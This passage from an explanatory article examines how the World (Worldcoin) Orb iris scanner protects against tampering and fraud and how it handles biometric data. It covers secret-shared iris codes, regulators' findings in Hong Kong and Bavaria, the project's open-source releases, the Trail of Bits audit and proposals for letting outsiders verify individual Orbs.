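To stop attackers from changing the software without opening the case, the processor starts only software that carries an approved signature, a check called secure boot. The operating system also compares its files with expected fingerprints and won't load any that have been altered. *Hacking the Orb*, a talk at the 2023 Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany, dealt with these defences. Its abstract also lists restrictions on where the Orb can write files and run programs. The speaker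 pointed out that anyone who compromised an Orb could generate fake sign-ups and collect cryptocurrency, conceded that "everything can always be hacked", and invited ideas on how to do it. The abstract doesn't name the speaker or an employer, so it can't serve as an independent assessment.

The white paper is fairly open about the remaining risks: Nvidia's software might have a flaw, the maker of the secure element might be careless, or the project's foundation might sign malicious software. In the worst case WorldDAO describes, someone involved in manufacturing gets a false key into the registry without having to break into an Orb. Producing fake World IDs would then be "straightforward", and only audits or odd patterns in the data would reveal it. At the time, Tools for Humanity could also log in to Orbs remotely to repair them, which made its staff's accounts worth stealing.

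Several countermeasures aim to detect an Orb that has already been compromised. GPS helps the company notice an Orb that isn't where it should be, although an attacker in control of the device might be able to make it report a false position. Outside firms therefore inspect operations in person. The white paper also proposes paying randomly chosen members to verify again at a different Orb. An Orb that had issued World IDs to invented people would stand out because few of its supposed customers would return. The foundation could then block the World IDs from that Orb, and any honest people who had used it would have to visit another one.

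The company also pays outsiders who report security flaws through a public programme on HackerOne, which covers the published hardware designs. The white paper suggested a separate reward, in WLD, for each new way of spoofing the Orb, but that scheme doesn't seem to have started. It would be a cheap way to get some of the missing evidence, because the people testing the Orb with fakes would have no reason to favour the company.

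### Stolen logins and sold identities

In 2023, according to TechCrunch, hackers installed password-stealing malware on the devices of Orb operators. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin nears 100m funding round amid security concerns* relayed the report, which involved the logins of at least seven operators, whose accounts had no two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication would probably have helped, while a better Orb would not. The Orb's design should have limited the damage, since the key that signs results is separate from an operator's password.

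That August, the security firm CertiK disclosed a flaw in how the project approved operators that could have let someone become one without the usual vetting. Worldcoin fixed the flaw, which again did not involve the Orb's cameras or chips.

The sale of World IDs is harder to solve. After reports of a black market, the company told Gizmodo in 2023 that it had no problem with traded iris scans, but that it had detected several hundred cases in which World IDs ended up in a third party's app. That was well below 0.1% of the 1.7 million people enrolled at the time. But the figure includes only the cases the company noticed, and people who willingly sell their World IDs won't report it. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT has since argued that the trade in verified accounts undermines the project's original goal, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

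No sensor can stop someone from selling their World ID, because the seller is a living person who hasn't enrolled before. To support later checks, the Orb sends a signed picture of the person's face to their phone, and the app can compare it with a selfie whenever someone uses the World ID. This was still a plan in 2023. By April 2026 the company was promoting it under the name Deep Face, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*.

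WorldDAO's copy of the white paper recommends face checks on phones only for "applications with lower stakes", because a phone might not be running the right software and its camera feed might be false. For more security, people would have to return to an Orb. Tools for Humanity now describes Deep Face as one of the "critical tools for enterprises" facing large losses from deepfakes, which seems to be a high-stakes use. The company may well have improved the technology since 2023, but the original objection was to relying on phones at all.

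The company's other remedy is to let people reclaim a World ID by returning to an Orb, which would reissue it. This would help people whose IDs are stolen and make buying an ID risky, since the seller could take it back after being paid. But each app recognises a returning World ID by a number unique to that app, and reissuing the ID may reset that number, which could let someone claim a one-off reward twice.

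Ludwig expects people to re-enrol from time to time, in which case a buyer would need the seller's help each time. The white paper says that none of this fully prevents collusion. Someone who agreed to be scanned for money would probably take a selfie for money too. Repeated checks still make a bought identity more expensive to use, so they should protect a weekly video meeting better than a single token payment.

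In June 2026 the company said it planned to adapt the Orb for self-service, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Without operators, there would be no operator logins to steal and no one on commission who might ignore fraud. But there would also be no operator to notice a customer wearing a mask or a man at the door collecting everyone's phones.

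## What leaves the Orb, and what outsiders can check

While someone stands in front of the Orb, it keeps their pictures in encrypted temporary memory. Tools for Humanity promises on its product page that the Orb doesn't store these pictures and deletes them completely after the check. Before deleting them, the Orb sends the iris code to servers for the uniqueness check and the pictures to the person's phone.

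*Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review* (2024), by Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, consultants at the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the most detailed outside account of the first route. In the software they examined, the Orb combined the iris code with the person's user ID and its own device ID, then computed a short digital fingerprint of the result, which the secure element signed. The Orb sent the iris code, the signature, the operator's ID and the software version to the servers in a single encrypted request.

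The user ID and iris code therefore arrived at the servers together. The Worldcoin Foundation, which is legally responsible for the data, has since told regulators that iris codes are not linked to World IDs or names. That could still be true if the servers separated the iris code from the user ID on arrival, but the consultants didn't review the servers.

The second route is Personal Custody. The Orb encrypts the pictures with the user's key. The project told Blockworks (*Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*) that only the user can decrypt them, inside World App. The 2023 arrangement was less private. People could opt in to giving the project their pictures, which the Orb encrypted with the project's key, saved to its internal drive and uploaded. Czarnota and colleagues confirmed that the Orb couldn't decrypt them, but anyone with the project's matching private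 key could. The Orb neither saved nor uploaded pictures of people who didn't opt in.

### Splitting the iris code

To recognise a returning person, the system needs some data derived from their iris at the first visit, even if the pictures themselves have been deleted.

Until 14 May 2024, the Orb sent out the iris code itself, which the foundation stored as plain text in a database, according to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025). The next day the foundation introduced secure multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a share of every code and compare codes without reassembling them. Each share looks meaningless by itself.

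As a simplified example, suppose one entry in a code is 1. The system picks a random number, say 734, and gives it to one party and −733 to another. The shares add up to 1, but neither party can work out the entry from its own share. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so the size of a share reveals nothing. When a newcomer arrives, the parties calculate with their shares, exchange scrambled intermediate results, and learn whether the new code is too close to an old one.

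This protects people only if the parties don't pool their shares, so it matters who they are. In the original arrangement, one of them was Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation. The foundation also had a data-processing agreement with Tools for Humanity, and it pointed out to the Bavarian authority that its agreements with both companies set a penalty for merging shares. Contracts between a foundation, its subsidiary and the company that designed the system are a fairly weak barrier. By 2025, Tools for Humanity was telling Forrester that three entities outside both World and Tools for Humanity held the data. That is an improvement, but outsiders still have to trust the three not to combine their shares. In ABY3, a three-party method cited in Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review)* (2024), any two parties could rebuild the data together.

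It also matters where the iris code is split into shares, because a server that received the whole code could keep a copy. The company promises on its product page that the Orb itself encodes and encrypts the iris image, but doesn't specify which computer creates the shares. Least Authority has reviewed the server-side protocol twice, which is useful evidence about the servers but not about the Orb.

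### What regulators found

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner sent staff on ten covert visits to six Orb locations in December 2023 and January 2024, then entered the sites with court warrants. By then the project had scanned 8,302 people in the city. In May 2024 the commissioner ordered it to stop scanning there.

PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* found that the project would keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train its software. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete pictures, though it would be consistent with the opt-in uploads. The published findings don't distinguish between people who opted in and people who didn't.

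The commissioner also considered face images unnecessary, because operators could see for themselves that a customer was human. This isn't very convincing, since the Orb's designers wanted to avoid relying on the word of an operator who might earn a commission. The commissioner's criticism about mistakes was more convincing. The consent form warned that the system might wrongly conclude that someone had already signed up, but people had no way to report such an error. The foundation told Blockhead that it operated lawfully (*Hong Kong Cracks Down on Worldcoin's Data Collection Practices*, 2024).

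The Bavarian authority, which led the European investigation, reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text. It ordered the foundation to erase the codes and shares collected through its European business between July 2023 and December 2024, to obtain explicit consent in future, and to let people erase their data. Until the foundation met the last two requirements, it would have to stop comparing newcomers with stored data. The deadlines for complying start only once the decision becomes final, and the foundation intended to appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). No ruling on an appeal seems to have been published.

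The foundation replied that it had erased the whole codes voluntarily when it introduced the shares, that its security went well beyond industry standards, and that a hacker who stole the codes couldn't tell whose they were. It also argued that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID, because users could then have their codes erased.

The conflict in this last objection is real, because someone whose shares have been deleted will look like a new person to the next Orb. The project could cancel the old World ID at the same time so that nobody has two at once, but a person banned from a website could still return with a new one. The authority put the individual's right to erasure first. If the decision stands, uniqueness will be weaker than the project advertises, at least in Europe.

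The foundation also argued, much less convincingly, that iris codes are not personal data, partly because nobody else could recreate them without an Orb's cameras and a "proprietary, non-public algorithm". This was an odd argument to make in May 2024, five months after the project had published its iris-recognition software. The version running on Orbs may have differed from the public one, but each release that helps outsiders check the Orb also helps anyone with a sharp enough picture of your eye compute your code. The argument also fits poorly with a claim that Tools for Humanity had asked Trail of Bits to test in August 2023, that no personally identifiable information "except the iris code" left the Orb.

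Even with its legal powers, the authority had not yet been able to verify that the new system was in place and the whole codes were gone, so it ordered that the codes be erased as a precaution. Its decision did not cover the security of mobile Orbs.

### What the project has published

The company's timeline has the 2023 Orb launching "completely open sourced". This is wrong. "Much of the Orb is open-source", the wording on the same page and in Tools for Humanity's *About the Orb*, is more accurate. The main releases are:

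- January 2023: engineering files for the 2023 Orb and its battery
- December 2023: the iris-recognition software
- March 2024: the core Orb software, which runs the capture and communicates with the servers, and some code for the secure element
- September 2025: circuit boards of the current model, Diamond

When the core software came out, Blockworks listed World App and the uniqueness service as the main parts still closed. Tools for Humanity now describes its multi-party software as open source too. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) reports another release in September 2026, a toolkit for phones. It helps people prove something about themselves, such as their age, without revealing the underlying data, but it doesn't make the Orb easier to check.

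Anyone can view the Diamond files in a browser on a website run by Allspice. According to Allspice (2026), Tools for Humanity chose the site because its usual design program requires a paid licence even to open a file. Outsiders can't yet contribute much to the software. Worldcoin warns in its developers' guide that it doesn't have time to review code changes they propose.

Anyone may use, change or sell the main public software under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, but the 2023 hardware files come with a "Responsible Use License" that restricts some uses. The Worldcoin Foundation promised to review the restrictions within about two years of publication and lift them no more than two years after that, so they should end by about January 2027.

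None of this is enough to build a working Orb. The 2023 files lack the tamper-detection boards and the board that connects the main electronics to the front. The foundation couldn't publish the connecting board because it contains suppliers' proprietary information. The Diamond release is closer to something you could manufacture. *Diamond Orb Mainboard v4.7* (2025) explains which folder to send to a circuit-board factory and which to the assembler. But that release covers only the electronics, and a complete Orb also needs its optics, casing and private software. Even a perfect replica couldn't issue World IDs, because its key wouldn't be in the project's registry. The white paper suggested selling Orbs without registered keys for people to experiment with, but they don't seem to be on sale.

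### What it withholds

The project keeps its fraud checks and the details of its tamper detection private to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable for the tamper sensors, which don't need images of anyone's face. Secrecy is harder to justify for the fraud checks, because they analyse the pictures people worry about, and a reader of the public code can't see what those checks do with them.

WorldDAO's copy of the white paper proposes a compromise in which public code runs the secret fraud software inside a "jail" that stops it from saving or uploading anything. Outsiders could then verify the jail without seeing the software inside. This is a good idea, but it works only if outsiders can read the code that Orbs actually run.

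Outsiders can't currently check all of the Orb's software, because some of it is private. According to Worldcoin's *How we do open source*, the developers work on a private version of the core program and make the public one by manually deleting everything related to fraud. The public version is therefore less up to date and lacks the history of changes. The tools that assemble the Orb's operating system are also private, as is the code for the processor's secure area. The developers plan to publish some of this, including the updater, and eventually to merge the two versions of the core program. Some of the private code depends on other companies' software, which the project can't release under its licenses.

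### The Trail of Bits audit

Tools for Humanity gave the Orb's private source code to one outside group, Trail of Bits, which it commissioned to review the device's software in August 2023. The firm's three consultants spent a total of six engineer-weeks on version 3.0.10. They also had documentation and two test Orbs. One was in the production configuration, though the company had left it unlocked so that the consultants could log in.

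They tested four claims: that the default sign-up sent nothing personal except the iris code, that the Orb couldn't decrypt pictures from people who had opted in, that it took nothing from a phone beyond the QR code, and that it handled the iris code securely. They found nothing that contradicted these claims, and no directly exploitable flaws relevant to the review's goals.

Trail of Bits lists 12 findings: one of high severity, three medium, one low, six informational and one undetermined. The most serious flaw was in ZBar, the open-source library that reads the QR code on a customer's phone. When the consultants fed it large numbers of malformed barcodes, it sometimes read parts of memory it shouldn't have. In the worst case, an attacker might have been able to take over an Orb by showing it a specially made barcode, though the consultants didn't try this. A medium-severity flaw made such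 an attack easier, because the Orb accepted many types of barcode when it needed only QR codes. The company fixed both problems.

The other medium findings were loose settings for the Orb's internet connections, which the company partly fixed, and unsafe use of outside tools in its development process, which it fixed. By the follow-up review, it had fully resolved seven of the 12 issues and partly resolved three.

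The updater downloaded a list of components to install without checking the list's signature. The code included the check, but a developer had switched it off and left a note to enable it later. The consultants rated this finding informational because another safeguard should have blocked a malicious update, but they hadn't tested that safeguard. The company has since fixed the problem.

This was a serious review, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. Its scope was narrow, though. By agreement, it excluded:

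- the hardware, the bootloader (the program that starts the Orb) and the interface to the secure element
- the servers
- malicious employees
- whether Orbs in the field behave as claimed

The consultants also ran out of time to thoroughly test the neural networks or the software supplied with parts such as the thermal camera. They assumed the company had good intentions and did not look for hidden malicious software. The audit is therefore decent evidence that competent engineers wrote the Orb's software with care, but it is not evidence against deception by the company.

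The Trail of Bits review is also old. By March 2024, when the company released the report, Orbs were already running version 4.0.34, according to Coinlive. The review took place before the project began splitting iris codes, and it describes no transfer of pictures to people's phones, so Trail of Bits did not examine the two main protections the company now advertises. No later independent audit of the Orb's software seems to be public.

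### Checking a particular Orb

Even if the published code were complete, current and free of mistakes, a person standing in front of an Orb couldn't tell whether that Orb was running it. The white paper acknowledges this and proposes several remedies, most of which it describes as research.

Reproducible builds would let outsiders check whether the software the company installs on Orbs matches the source code, which is hard to do by inspecting compiled software. Anyone could compile the source code themselves and should get a file identical to the company's. Outsiders can't do this for the whole system while the fraud checks and operating-system tools stay private. A weaker alternative is to compile each release in public view, so that people can at least trace a change in the source code to the software that includes it.

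A matching file still doesn't prove that a given Orb uses it. To prove that, the white paper proposes attestation. Your phone would send the Orb a random number, and the Orb would sign it using keys from both its secure element and its Nvidia processor. The phone would check the signatures against the project's registry. The processor's secure area would also send a fingerprint of the installed software, which the phone could compare with that of the published version. The company's servers already hold keys for checking that an Orb is authentic, and the proposal would give the public a similar ability. World App has no publicly known feature that does this.

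Attestation depends on the chips reporting accurately, so the white paper describes reading the Orb's storage directly as the better option. Tools for Humanity says the current model has a removable SD card in the battery compartment that can hold copies of the operating system. An inspector might be able to remove the card and examine the software on another computer. This is the most concrete progress so far on any of these remedies, but the company doesn't appear to have published a procedure for such inspections or the results of one.

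A dishonest manufacturer could still fool the inspector by hiding a second memory chip inside the Orb and starting the device from that. The white paper proposes inspecting the hardware of a random sample of Orbs too. It also suggests publishing a list of every Orb with its location and number of sign-ups, so that anyone could visit a registered Orb to check that it exists and hasn't been taken apart in a lab. The outside firms that inspect the project's operations don't seem to have published any reports.
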